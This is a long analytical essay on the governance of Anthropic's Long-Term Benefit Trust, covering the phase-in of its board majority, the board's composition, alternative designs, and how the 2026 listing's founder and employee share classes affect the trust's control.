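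The mention of profit also makes it harder to distinguish breaking the rules from making an unpopular decision. The same reader asked whether the trustees' duty to see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission requires them to ensure the company is profitable. If it does, investors could argue that trustees who repeatedly chose cautious directors were neglecting half of their duty. A court might well reject that argument, but trustees who serve part-time, with no income from their stock, may not want to spend two years on a lawsuit.

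The company's right to sue the trustees probably became less of a threat as the trust filled its board seats. The board ordinarily decides whether a company goes to court, and directors elected by the trustees would be unlikely to approve suing the trustees without a strong reason. Large stockholders wouldn't have needed the board's permission to sue.

### The secret agreement

Until late October 2026, reading the charter could settle few of these disputes because so much depended on the Trust Agreement. In 2024, Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to publish the agreement, or at least to let someone he trusted read it under a confidentiality agreement and report any serious concerns. More than two years later, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish it, and noted that the trust didn't have to make any public filings about it.

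Secrecy also made changes to the Trust Agreement hard to detect. Outsiders could buy each new version of the charter from Delaware and compare it with the old one, but they might never have learned that stockholders and trustees had rewritten the agreement. Stein-Perlman therefore also asked Anthropic to commit to promptly announcing certain major changes to the trust. There is no public sign that stockholders ever used the failsafe, but before October 2026 this was only weak evidence that they hadn't.

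Anthropic filed the agreement with its listing application that month, as loops had thought it might. It redacted large parts of the commercial contracts in the same package, including prices and revenue targets. But Rijo doesn't list the trust and founder agreements (Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2) among the redacted documents.

All the readings of the charter above predate that filing. The filing lets anyone check them against the Trust Agreement, starting with whether stockholders can replace trustees without the board and how large a stake a stockholder needs to sue. It may be less helpful for the period from 2023 to 2026, because Anthropic could have revised the agreement for the listing. The listing also changed who can override the trust. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can do so.

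## Did the phase-in leave investors in control during the formative years?

The trust could elect only a minority of the board until November 2024, even if shareholders never changed its rights. By then Anthropic had found its main investors, released three generations of models and committed itself to competing at the frontier. Counting directors helps show whether investors controlled the company in those years, but it is harder to judge whether an earlier trust majority would have changed anything.

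### Anthropic's case for waiting

In 2023 Anthropic called the trust's design a "considered hypothesis" that it wasn't ready to recommend to other companies. It argued that the phase-in would let it correct mistakes early, that a young company works best with few stakeholders, and that checks matter more as the company's effects on outsiders grow.

The phase-in gave Anthropic little experience to learn from, because the trust elected only one director in the 18 months between the creation of the Class T stock and November 2024. The company could also have corrected the trust by amending its documents, although a weak trust would have done less damage before everyone agreed on the amendment.

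The preference for few stakeholders has some academic support. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who wrote a paper with Idan Reiter on the governance of AI companies, told *Harvard Law* (Gioino, 2026) that managers and investors at Anthropic now also need the agreement of the trust or its directors, which can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. An early majority wouldn't have required a larger board, though, because the trust's directors would have taken some of the five existing seats.

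The disagreement is mostly about Anthropic's claim that its effects grow with its size. If a company's potential for harm depends on its current size, light oversight carries little risk while the company is small. But oversight would matter most in the early years if a company's early choices largely determine what it does once it is large.

### The criticism, and who makes it

Someone who accepts that Anthropic did little harm in 2022 can still worry that the trust's power came too late, because early decisions limit later ones. Founders hire people who like their strategy and pay them partly in shares, which gives the staff a stake in continuing it. Investors put in money expecting a certain kind of growth. Engineers build systems around one supplier's chips, which makes switching expensive. Rivals respond to a strong model with stronger ones, which the company then feels it has to match.

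Directors who join later can refuse new deals, but they can't return money the company has already raised or replace the staff. They may also come to take the company's strategy for granted.

Events at OpenAI in November 2023 support part of this argument. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board had the legal power to stand by its decision, but it reinstated Altman, and the directors most concerned about safety left. The episode shows that staff and investors can defeat a board once a company is valuable. However, OpenAI's nonprofit had controlled the for-profit company from the start, which counts against the idea that early legal control would prevent such a defeat.

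The trust's best-known critics have mostly focused on issues other than the timing of the phase-in. In *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman criticised the shareholders' override and the secrecy around it. He explicitly declined to argue for maximising the trust's power, and accepted that others might need power over it, if only "to appease investors". Daniel Colson came closer to the timing argument when he warned TIME that Anthropic might accept damaging terms the next time it needed capital.

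Legal scholars have likewise focused on the structure rather than the schedule. *Aligned Restructuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) contrasts the trust and OpenAI's former capped-profit model with usual start-up practice. For *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) interviewed Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, in November 2026. They discussed what would make safety commitments last when they conflict sharply with profit, as well as the trustees and the share classes in Anthropic's listing documents.

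Some of the press criticism in 2026 was that investors had too little power. Bilanz described a trust with enormous influence under undisclosed rules, and Kahn reported complaints that the trust and the founders' planned voting shares would leave public shareholders with little say. The opposite claim, that investors had too much power during the phase-in, comes mainly from combining Stein-Perlman's doubts about shareholders with the trust's late majority.

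### Who had the votes

Investors never had a majority of Anthropic's board during the phase-in. They were guaranteed one seat, which Yasmin Razavi held. They may also have had some say over the other seats that the trust didn't control, but founders held most of those.

| Period | Founders | Investors' director | Trust's directors | Other | Votes needed if all attend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
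| Mid-2023 to May 2024 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 (Muehlhauser) | 3 of 4 |
| End of May 2024 to May 2025 | 2 | 1 | 1 (Kreps) | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| End of May 2025 to February 2026 | 2 | 1 | 2 (Kreps, Hastings) | 0 | 3 of 5 |

The founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, didn't have a majority either, but on a board of four they could block any motion by voting against it together. To pass one, they needed the vote of one of the other two directors. Razavi could neither pass nor block a motion alone.

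The chief executive's tie-breaking vote further strengthened the founders. It was in the charter by March 2025, when the board still had four members. If the Amodeis voted for an ordinary motion and Razavi and Jay Kreps voted against it, Dario Amodei could break the tie in his own favour, unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least two months that spring, the two founders could pass most motions even if the investors' director and the trust's director both opposed them. By then, the trust had held the right to elect a majority for several months.

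Reed Hastings's arrival in May 2025 reduced the founders' power more than the formal phase-in had. It brought the board to five directors, and the Amodeis held only two of the seats, so the other three directors could outvote them.

Luke Muehlhauser's seat also makes the early board look less investor-controlled. He worked at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on risks from AI. A commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had a "weak impression" that Open Philanthropy could fill his seat until the trust did. According to the commenter, the plan was for the trust to elect a fifth director and eventually replace Muehlhauser and Daniela Amodei. If that was the plan, Anthropic abandoned it, since Daniela Amodei stayed and the board grew to seven.

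### Founders or investors

Investors can have power without electing directors. A company that needs billions of dollars for computing has to consider what its investors want, and private contracts may give them vetoes. Another commenter on Stein-Perlman's post argued that Amazon and Google probably had more power than the employees or the trust. The commenter thought the most important power was the ability to pause AI development for months or years, and doubted that Amazon and Google would invest billions in a company that might do that.

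According to two replies, the investors might have thought a pause unlikely or accepted the risk. Suppose an investment has a 70% chance of returning ten times the money and a 30% chance of returning nothing because the company pauses. On average it still returns seven times the money, so an investor could reasonably buy it without any power to prevent the pause. The size of Amazon's investment is therefore weak evidence that Amazon had control.

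There is better evidence that the founders set the company's direction. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research and didn't release it to the public until March 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in between. A board that followed investors' short-term interests would probably have released Claude sooner, though it isn't known whether any investor objected to waiting.

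Dario Amodei made a similar claim about the company's direction in October 2026, when he answered criticism from Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei traced many of the decisions Calvin disliked to a "basic theory of change that we have held for many years". According to this theory, Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and it has much more influence if its models are at the frontier.

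He also listed decisions that had cost the company money in the past year, such as strong safeguards against biological misuse and support for SB 53, a California AI law. Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions had come at substantial cost. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but it fits the board's composition, since the founders had the votes to stop anyone else from changing their strategy.

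Founders and investors also both wanted Anthropic to raise money and build better models, so its pursuit of those goals doesn't show which group was in control. An investor who liked the founders' strategy had no reason to fight for control. Critics would be more accurate to say that the phase-in left the founders in control, with investors who had chosen to back them.

This version is still a criticism, because Anthropic said it created the trust in response to the pressure directors face to serve stockholders, and founders are stockholders too. Founders also have ambitions for their company that a neutral trustee might not share.

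### What Anthropic decided before November 2024

Many of the decisions that shaped Anthropic came before the trust could elect a board majority, and most of those came before it had elected any directors.

| Date | Decision | Trust-elected directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Raises $580 million, largely from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues | None (no trust yet) |
| March 2023 | Releases Claude to the public | None (no trust yet) |
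| September 2023 | Adopts its first Responsible Scaling Policy | 0 |
| September 2023 | Agrees to an investment of up to $4 billion from Amazon | 0 |
| October 2023 | Agrees to an investment of up to $2 billion from Google | 0 |
| March 2024 | Releases the Claude 3 models | 0 |
| June 2024 | Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 |
| October 2024 | Revises the Responsible Scaling Policy | 1 |
| November 2024 | Agrees to a further $4 billion from Amazon | 1 |

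The last deal came in the same month as the trust's right to a majority, perhaps a few days before it or after.

Some of these decisions hardly restricted later directors. The Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, is the company's own, and the board can revise it, as it did in October 2024. The first version also favoured caution, and a board with no trust-elected directors approved it. Anyone who argues that the early board set bad habits has to take that approval into account.

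The release of Claude 3 is a better example for the critics. Anthropic said the largest model, Opus, outperformed its competitors on most common tests. Some outsiders who had talked with the company's leaders had believed Anthropic would avoid pushing the frontier, although employees later disputed that it had ever committed to this. Directors elected later could delay the next model, but they couldn't restore a reputation for holding back or undo any response from competitors.

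The Amazon and Google investments were permanent but gave the two companies no votes. The investments mattered more because both companies also supply Anthropic's computing power. Still, Anthropic took on most of its obligations later. Mowshowitz reports that Calvin's list of Anthropic's recent decisions included $500 billion in computing deals, all from a period when the trust had the right to elect a board majority.

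Most of the money Anthropic raised also came later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz gives the total as $141 billion by October 2026. TIME's figures put it at about $7.7 billion in May 2024, or around 5% of that. The comparison understates the importance of the early rounds, since a dollar invested in 2023 bought a much larger share of the company than one invested in 2026. But a trust that could elect a board majority from November 2024 had the chance to influence the terms on which Anthropic raised most of its money.

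Anthropic's hardest decision to reverse may have been its first, to do safety research by building frontier models and selling access to them. It made that choice at its founding, two years before the Class T stock existed, so a faster phase-in from 2023 would have come too late to affect it.

The schedule is also responsible for only part of the trust's late arrival. About 63 months passed between the start of 2021 and April 2026, when directors from the trust first made up a majority:

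- For 28 months, the trust did not yet exist.
- For the next 18 months, the schedule limited it to a minority.
- For the last 17 months, it could have elected a majority but hadn't.

The phase-in therefore accounts for less than a third of the wait.

### Advice without a majority

Before they could elect a majority, trustees could also influence the company by advising it. Their most definite role came from the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic promised them the results of capability tests and required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy. According to a comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Anthropic also promised in an update to the policy to give the trust enough oversight to "identify any areas of non-compliance".

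If Anthropic followed these rules, the trustees saw test results for Claude 3 and gave their views on the October 2024 revision of the policy. That revision is the closest thing to a documented case of consultation during the phase-in. But nobody has published what the trustees advised, or whether the company changed anything in response. There is no public example of the trustees' advice stopping or delaying a decision before November 2024.

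Later descriptions of the trustees' advice, such as Kahn's in October 2026, give no examples either. When two of the original trustees left in January 2026, Anthropic quoted Daniela Amodei thanking them for their work in the trust's "formative period". By her description, the trust was still taking shape long after the period when critics wanted it to restrain the company.

Stein-Perlman considered the trust's role in the scaling policy "nice but much less important than power over board seats". He was right that advice is limited, since the company can ignore it. How much that matters depends on the consequences of ignoring it. A trustee could resign and say why, which would embarrass a company that presents itself as careful.

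The schedule gave the trustees some additional influence before they had the formal power to elect a majority. Everyone knew they would have that power by 2027 at the latest, so a chief executive who dismissed their concerns in 2023 risked facing a board of their choosing a few years later. This influence depended on the trustees seeming likely to use the power when it came, and the empty seats after November 2024 probably made that seem less likely.

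### The debate over a "powerless" trust

Stein-Perlman's doubts about the trust applied at every stage of the schedule. He argued that the override could restrain the trust even if nobody used it, because trustees who expected to lose their powers would avoid provoking the stockholders. The public facts in May 2024 were consistent with a trust "quite subordinate to stockholders", and he suspected that Anthropic kept the terms private because they would look bad.

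He later came to think the override thresholds reasonable, but his point about the effect of an unused threat survived.

Fried expects the same effect but approves of it. He told Gioino that the override, which he calls a kill switch, makes the arrangement workable because the trustees "don't want to be thrown out" and will back off if investors strongly object. His standard example of the alternative is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they refused to renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion in the following months, and in 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights.

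Fried and Stein-Perlman largely agree about how Anthropic's trust would behave in a serious dispute, but disagree about whether that is a defect. In Fried's view, a trust that retreats avoids a fight that would damage both the investors and the mission. Stein-Perlman was concerned about a dispute over catastrophic risk, in which retreating would defeat the trust's purpose. In a comment under his post, he wrote that the "whole point" of the trust was to act against the interests of people with enormous incentives, and that this would be hard even if the lawyers had drafted its terms in good faith.

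Other readers of the post thought it was a mistake to focus on formal powers. One suggested that Anthropic's board might be as powerless as the trust, and another thought employees and leaders had more practical power than the board "by a wide margin". OpenAI's crisis supports their view. If they are right, the phase-in mattered less than either side thought, because a trust with three directors in 2023 would still have had to persuade Dario Amodei and his staff.

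Another commenter proposed that the trust's purpose was to free the leaders from shareholders rather than to restrain them. Someone objected that public benefit corporation law already lets directors weigh other interests. The objection holds for lawsuits, but the law doesn't stop shareholders from voting out directors who displease them. A trust-elected majority makes that harder. On this view, the founders took a risk by accepting a slow phase-in, because they had less protection from investors until it was complete.

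### Would a trust majority have chosen differently?

There is no direct evidence that a trust-elected majority would have made different decisions during the phase-in. No trustee or trust-elected director has publicly said that the board made a wrong decision in that period, but confidentiality would make such a statement unlikely even if one of them thought so.

The best indirect evidence in favour is the makeup of the first group of trustees, which included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. If the five trustees had chosen three directors in mid-2023, they might have picked a specialist in AI risk, who might have questioned the timing of Claude 3 or asked for conditions in the Amazon agreement.

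But Anthropic's own board had picked those trustees, partly for their understanding of AI's "risks, benefits, and trajectory", and people who strongly opposed the company's strategy were unlikely to accept the job. The trust's first choice of director was Kreps, a technology executive. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post guessed that his appointment had been in preparation for some time. If so, Christiano may have taken part in choosing him. In October 2026, Mowshowitz still thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

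Anthropic's conduct after November 2024 doesn't suggest a sharp change of direction. It kept raising money, buying computing power and releasing frontier models. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which came after the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't show that the risks were under control. Mowshowitz lists this among Calvin's complaints. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility.

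This continuity has two possible explanations. Directors elected by the trust might have approved the early decisions too, in which case the phase-in made no difference. Or they may have approved the later decisions because the early ones had left them little choice, as critics of the phase-in would expect. Minutes showing that directors wanted a different course and thought it was too late would support the second explanation, but Anthropic has published none.

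The trust elected its third director in February 2026, counting Chris Liddell. If it had been able to elect three of five directors from the first day but had worked at the same speed, it would have reached a majority no earlier than that, after every decision in the table above. The trustees might have moved faster with more at stake, but an earlier right to elect a majority would have helped only if they had used it much sooner than they used the rights they had.

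### Alternatives

#### A majority from the first day

Anthropic could have given the trust three of the five board seats when it created the Class T stock in May 2023. A majority elected by the trust would then have been in place for the Amazon and Google deals and the release of Claude 3. But the company would have needed candidates ready at the start, which would probably have meant delaying the funding round or letting the existing board help choose them.

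It is hard to know whether investors would have agreed. The Series C investors accepted a trust majority within four years when Anthropic had raised little more than $1 billion and had less bargaining power than it has now. They might have wanted a lower price, a stronger override or more vetoes in return. But Amazon and Google bought stock without votes, so they were willing to invest in a company whose board they couldn't elect. In May 2026, investors put in $65 billion although the trust already had the right to a majority.

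That later round shows what investors will accept from a very successful company with an override in place, but it is weaker evidence about 2023. Fried told Gioino that only three for-profit businesses have ever had guardians of a mission who could overrule investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati each founded a company after leaving OpenAI, and neither adopted such a structure. Their choice suggests that founders see a drawback in it, though it doesn't prove that investors would have refused it.

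#### A faster schedule

A lower funding total or a shorter wait would have been easier to meet. The dates below come from applying the charter's formula to press figures for Anthropic's funding, on the assumption that the board acted in the month the money arrived.

| Rule | Start of the right to a majority |
| --- | --- |
| $1 billion raised, then eight months | January 2024 |
| $6 billion raised, no wait | March 2024 |
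| $2 billion raised, then eight months | May 2024 |
| Actual rule: $6 billion raised, then eight months | November 2024 |

Only the $1 billion rule would clearly have given the trust a majority before Claude 3, and none of the rules would have done so before Amazon and Google agreed to invest in 2023. Anthropic was raising money so quickly that even a much lower threshold would have given the trust its majority only a few months earlier. Investors would therefore have had little reason to resist one, but the trustees would have had less time to find directors, and they were already behind schedule.

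#### Early vetoes

The trust could instead have had a veto over a few decisions while it could elect only a minority of the board. Those decisions might have included large investments by suppliers, changes that weakened the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the release of models above some level of capability.

Investors routinely ask for such vetoes themselves, and the 61% clause gave Anthropic's investors something close to one. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring is a precedent for a veto held by a body other than investors. According to Gioino, a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can veto safety-related decisions, and investors have continued to fund the company.

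A veto has drawbacks. The trustees were part-time, had no reported staff of their own, and would have had to judge difficult technical questions in days. By refusing a funding round the company needed, they could have put it out of business. A veto would also have let them block a bad proposal but not replace it with a better one, as a board majority can. And investors would have worried about how broadly the trustees might interpret "safety", as Unilever came to worry about a social mission.

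Of the three alternatives, a short list of vetoes would have answered the timing criticism most directly, because the vetoes would have applied from the trust's first day and wouldn't have depended on recruiting anyone to the board. The trustees would still have needed to disagree with the founders and be willing to use them.

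## What the stock market listing does to the trust's majority

Anthropic filed for its listing on 26 October 2026. The US Securities and Exchange Commission declared the registration effective on 18 November, the shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day, and Anthropic announced on 20 November that the sale had closed. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, a figure that excludes the extra shares the banks later bought.

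A new charter is therefore in force, replacing the September 2026 version that loops read. Zinner, citing the final prospectus, reports that the trust still elects four of the seven directors and that a general shareholder vote elects the other three. The trust kept its formal majority, but one of its four seats now comes with a condition, and the founders now decide the general vote.

### Five classes of stock

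Anthropic described five classes of common stock in the October filing:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and earlier shareholders, including the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that seven co-founders own, the Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
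| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |

Class F is a single share whose number of votes adjusts to the number of Class A votes. If Class A holders have 1,000 votes, the Class F share has about 1,004, and if Anthropic doubles the Class A stock, the Class F share's votes double to about 2,008. Anthropic can therefore keep selling shares to the public without reducing the founders' majority.

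The founders also own ordinary Class A stock, which Lichtenberg puts at about 240 million shares each. He reports that the 846.8 million Class N shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The seven founders would then own about a tenth of the company. Amazon, Google and the fund hold about a third of the company's stock in non-voting shares, so the founders have around 15% of the Class A votes. Together with the Class F votes, these give them about 57% of the general vote.

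Class N stock has the same financial rights as Class A. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, bought $26 billion of it alongside the public offering. Class N generally converts into Class A when a holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake on the open market, the buyers would therefore gain votes that Amazon never had. Those votes would dilute the other Class A holders' votes, but the founders would keep their 50.1%.

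### Who elects the other three directors

Until the listing, common holders elected two directors and preferred holders elected one. Now Class A and Class F holders vote together on all three seats, and Class F has a majority by itself. Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of these votes.

The new structure leaves out the class of stock that elected the preferred director. Preferred stock in a start-up normally converts into common stock when the company lists, so no separate group of preferred holders remains to elect anyone. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports from the filing that the trust and the Founder LLC can together elect every director, which leaves investors with no seat of their own.

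Yasmin Razavi, the preferred director, could still serve on the board, but she would need support from the founders or the trust. Reuters saw an early copy of the filing in September. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, its report in The Jerusalem Post, listed the three directors outside the trust's control as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and one person still to be named, who may have been Razavi or someone new. The founders could also have privately promised to back an investor's candidate, but investors would then be relying on a contract with the founders.

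Anthropic's investors thus lost their guaranteed director when the company raised the largest sum in its history. This fit the plan's purpose, since two people familiar with the matter had told The Information that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

### How the founders vote their share

The Founder LLC began with seven members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026) noticed in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the filing leaves out Mann, who is often counted as an eighth founder. Anthropic replied that it was "still fair" to call Mann a co-founder, but he has no part in directing the Class F vote.

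A majority of the founders who remain in the LLC decides how to vote the share:

| Founders remaining | Founders needed to direct the 50.1% |
| --- | --- |
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |

No single founder can direct the founders' group, unlike at companies where one person holds the controlling votes. But the group shrinks as founders leave. If only three members remained, two of them could choose three directors and decide every ordinary shareholder proposal.

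If the founders can't form a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes are cast for a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes also count for it, and it passes. In a deadlock, the outcome depends entirely on Class A, where the founders have only their ordinary shares. Seven people voting yes or no can't tie unless someone abstains, but six can, and either group could fail to reach a majority when there are several candidates for one seat.

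The founders don't need large stakes to keep this power. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, and Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over Class F. At the offering price of $83, the remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million. This lets the founders donate shares without handing control to whoever buys them. They could also run the company after giving up most of their financial interest in its success.

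Special voting shares are common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's version is unusual because a majority of the general vote elects only a minority of the board.

### When the founders' share lapses

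Class F disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, which would require five to leave. Class A holders would then have the whole general vote and could elect three directors themselves.

At that point the directors will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. One group will be up for election each year. On a seven-member board, the groups would probably have two, two and three members. Large American companies have mostly abandoned staggered terms and now elect every director annually, because investors wanted boards to respond to them faster.

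Staggered terms mainly slow down hostile takeovers. Suppose a buyer acquired more than half of the Class A stock after Class F was gone. If the three general seats were in different groups, the buyer would need three annual elections to win them all, and by default Delaware law doesn't let stockholders remove directors on a staggered board without cause. Even after winning all three seats, the buyer would have a minority of the seven directors, because the trust would still elect the other four.

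The staggered terms could also make trustees wait up to three years to replace a director they had lost confidence in, if the trust's directors serve three-year terms and Delaware's default rule applies to them. But a charter can depart from that default, and Anthropic describes the trust as generally able to remove its directors.

### The seat that decides the majority

While the founders remain, the trust's majority depends on a seat it does not fully control. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports for the Associated Press that the trust elects three directors outright. It nominates a fourth, but can seat or remove that director only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

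According to a summary on the Chinese news site ifeng, TechCrunch reported that the committee can also reject the trust's choice of this "designated" director, or the trust's decision to remove the director without cause, and send the question to an employee vote. This gives a purpose to Class E, the employees' stock, which votes only on certain limited matters. It probably also explains why Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors.

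loops mentioned no such condition in the September charter and simply counted four seats for the trust. The condition therefore probably arrived with the listing.

Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders, together with the employees, can overrule the trust. For the designated seat, the reported procedure supports him:

| Nominating committee | Employees | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
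| Approves the trust's choice | Don't vote | The trust has four directors |
| Rejects it | Side with the trust | The trust has four directors |
| Rejects it | Side with the committee | The trust has three directors of its own choosing |

If the founders control the committee, they still need the employees' support to keep the trust's candidate off the board. The employees can't intervene unless the committee objects first, so the trust gets its fourth director if it persuades either group.

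"Overrule" is still a strong word for this, because the founders and employees can refuse the trust's candidate, but the summaries of Ortutay and TechCrunch don't describe a power to choose someone else. If they refused every candidate, the board would have three directors from the trust and three from the general vote. Either side could then block a motion, unless the new charter kept the chief executive's casting vote, which would usually let Dario Amodei break the tie.

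The rule on removal may matter more than the rule on appointment. Suppose the trust's fourth director starts voting with the founders, giving them four votes to three. The trustees could try to remove the director, but the committee could object and the employees could support the objection. Waiting for the director's term to end might not help, because the director could stay until a successor took over, and the successor would need the same approval. The trustees would face fewer limits only if the director had done something serious enough to justify removal for cause.

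Ortutay doesn't mention the employee vote, and Mowshowitz's list of takeaways doesn't give the share of Class E votes needed to settle such a dispute. That share matters because a simple majority of votes cast would let a small, motivated group decide, while a threshold based on all Class E stock would favour whichever side wins when employees don't vote. The founders can't vote in the employees' ballot because they receive no Class E stock, but they manage the people who do vote.

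Employees may often side with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023. But many people joined Anthropic because of its stated concern about AI risk. If the trust objected to a dangerous release and the founders did not, some employees might consider the trustees more faithful to the mission.

The seat that has been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May may be the designated one. The trust elects three directors outright and had exactly three in office when Anthropic filed, and Ortutay calls the designated director the "seventh" on a board that then had six members. If so, the trustees could apparently have filled the seat on their own under the September charter, but because they waited, they now need the approval of the committee or the employees to regain a majority in office.

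### Controlled company status

Nasdaq treats a company as "controlled" if one person, group or company has more than half of the voting power for electing directors. KSL attributes Anthropic's controlled status to the trust's power over the board rather than to the founders' 50.1%.

A controlled company doesn't need a majority of independent directors, or independent directors to set executives' pay or choose board candidates, but it must still have an independent audit committee. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee.

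Because the trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq lets a founder sit on the committee that can challenge the trust's fourth director.

Daniela Amodei's seat on the committee doesn't by itself give the founders control of it. A Delaware board normally appoints its committees' members, so four directors elected by the trust might be able to vote her off, unless the charter or bylaws guarantee the founders a place. But the trust would first need to elect its fourth director, and the committee can challenge that appointment.

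Zinner reports that the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the committee. The notice gives the founders a chance to object, but Zinner doesn't describe any power to reject a trustee. Trustees can serve any number of one-year terms.

### Changing the trust's rights after the listing

The Class T share has no expiry date, unlike the Class F share, which will lapse if enough founders leave. But Anthropic has planned for the Class T stock ceasing to exist or passing to someone who doesn't share the mission. Anthropic's aim, as quoted by KSL, is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If either happened, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, which leave a board wide discretion.

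Before the listing, overriding the trust took either 85% of the voting stock or the support of three groups of shareholders. Two of those groups held preferred stock and disappear when that stock converts, so the three-group option can't have stayed the same.

It isn't clear what percentage replaced it, but the arithmetic of Class F limits what any test based on the general vote could do:

| Share of the general vote required | Class A votes needed if the founders agree | If the founders oppose it |
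| --- | --- | --- |
| More than half | None | Impossible |
| Two-thirds | 33% | Impossible |
| 75% | 50% | Impossible |
| 85% | 70% | Impossible |

Outside shareholders can reach only 49.9% of the vote without Class F, so under any such test they can't end the trust unless the founders agree or deadlock. The founders, who already have about 15% of the Class A votes, could meet a 75% test with about four in ten of the remaining Class A votes. Some of those could come from employees who own Class A stock. This would give founders and employees a second, more drastic way to overrule the trust, but it depends on a threshold and on shareholdings that Mowshowitz's summary doesn't give.

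A shareholder vote might not be enough, because the board must normally approve a charter amendment first and the trust normally gets a class vote on changes to its own rights. Unless the new charter removes that class vote, the trustees could refuse any amendment that took away their right to elect directors. If they refused, the founders could succeed only by a route the trust had accepted in advance, such as a power in the Trust Agreement to replace the trustees.

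### A lasting majority or founder control

Those who think the listing secures the trust's position see the change in who can threaten it as the most important. Critics had worried that investors could override the trust, but outside investors now have no guaranteed director and can't win a general vote against the founders. Even a hostile buyer who acquired every Class A share the founders don't own couldn't elect a director.

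The trust is also likely to gain influence over time, because selling shares can't dilute its rights and it doesn't depend on any particular person staying at the company. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders leave. That seems likely if the founders' hold on the nominating committee ends at the same time, although employees might keep their vote on the designated director.

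Listing also brings more scrutiny. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that he expected investors' questions to draw out much more information about the company. A listed company has to disclose major changes to its governance, so it would be harder to weaken the trust quietly.

The opposing case is that the trust now needs someone else's cooperation to elect a majority. From February to November 2026, it had the right to choose four directors by itself. It can now choose only three, one short of a majority, without the approval of the committee or the employees. Gadinis pointed out that trustees who disagree with the board would have to go to the effort of removing directors, and that "they may not be able to remove a majority".

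The founders also gained powers that the trust has never had. They can veto a merger in the shareholder vote even if all the trust's directors support it, and they decide ordinary shareholder proposals. Two of them also run the company day to day. As Popular AI notes, Anthropic states in the filing that the trust and its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asked who could say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. If investors demand something the founders think is reckless, the founders can refuse, and they are better protected than before. If the founders want to take the risk, only the board can stop them. The trust's three directors could block a motion on a board of six, provided the chief executive has no casting vote, but they would need a fourth vote to order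 a delay or replace the chief executive.

The founders' side of the argument is therefore stronger while they stay, and the trust's is stronger after they leave. The order matters because Anthropic created the trust to oversee decisions about very powerful AI, and AI is advancing quickly enough that many of those decisions could come before five of the seven founders have left.
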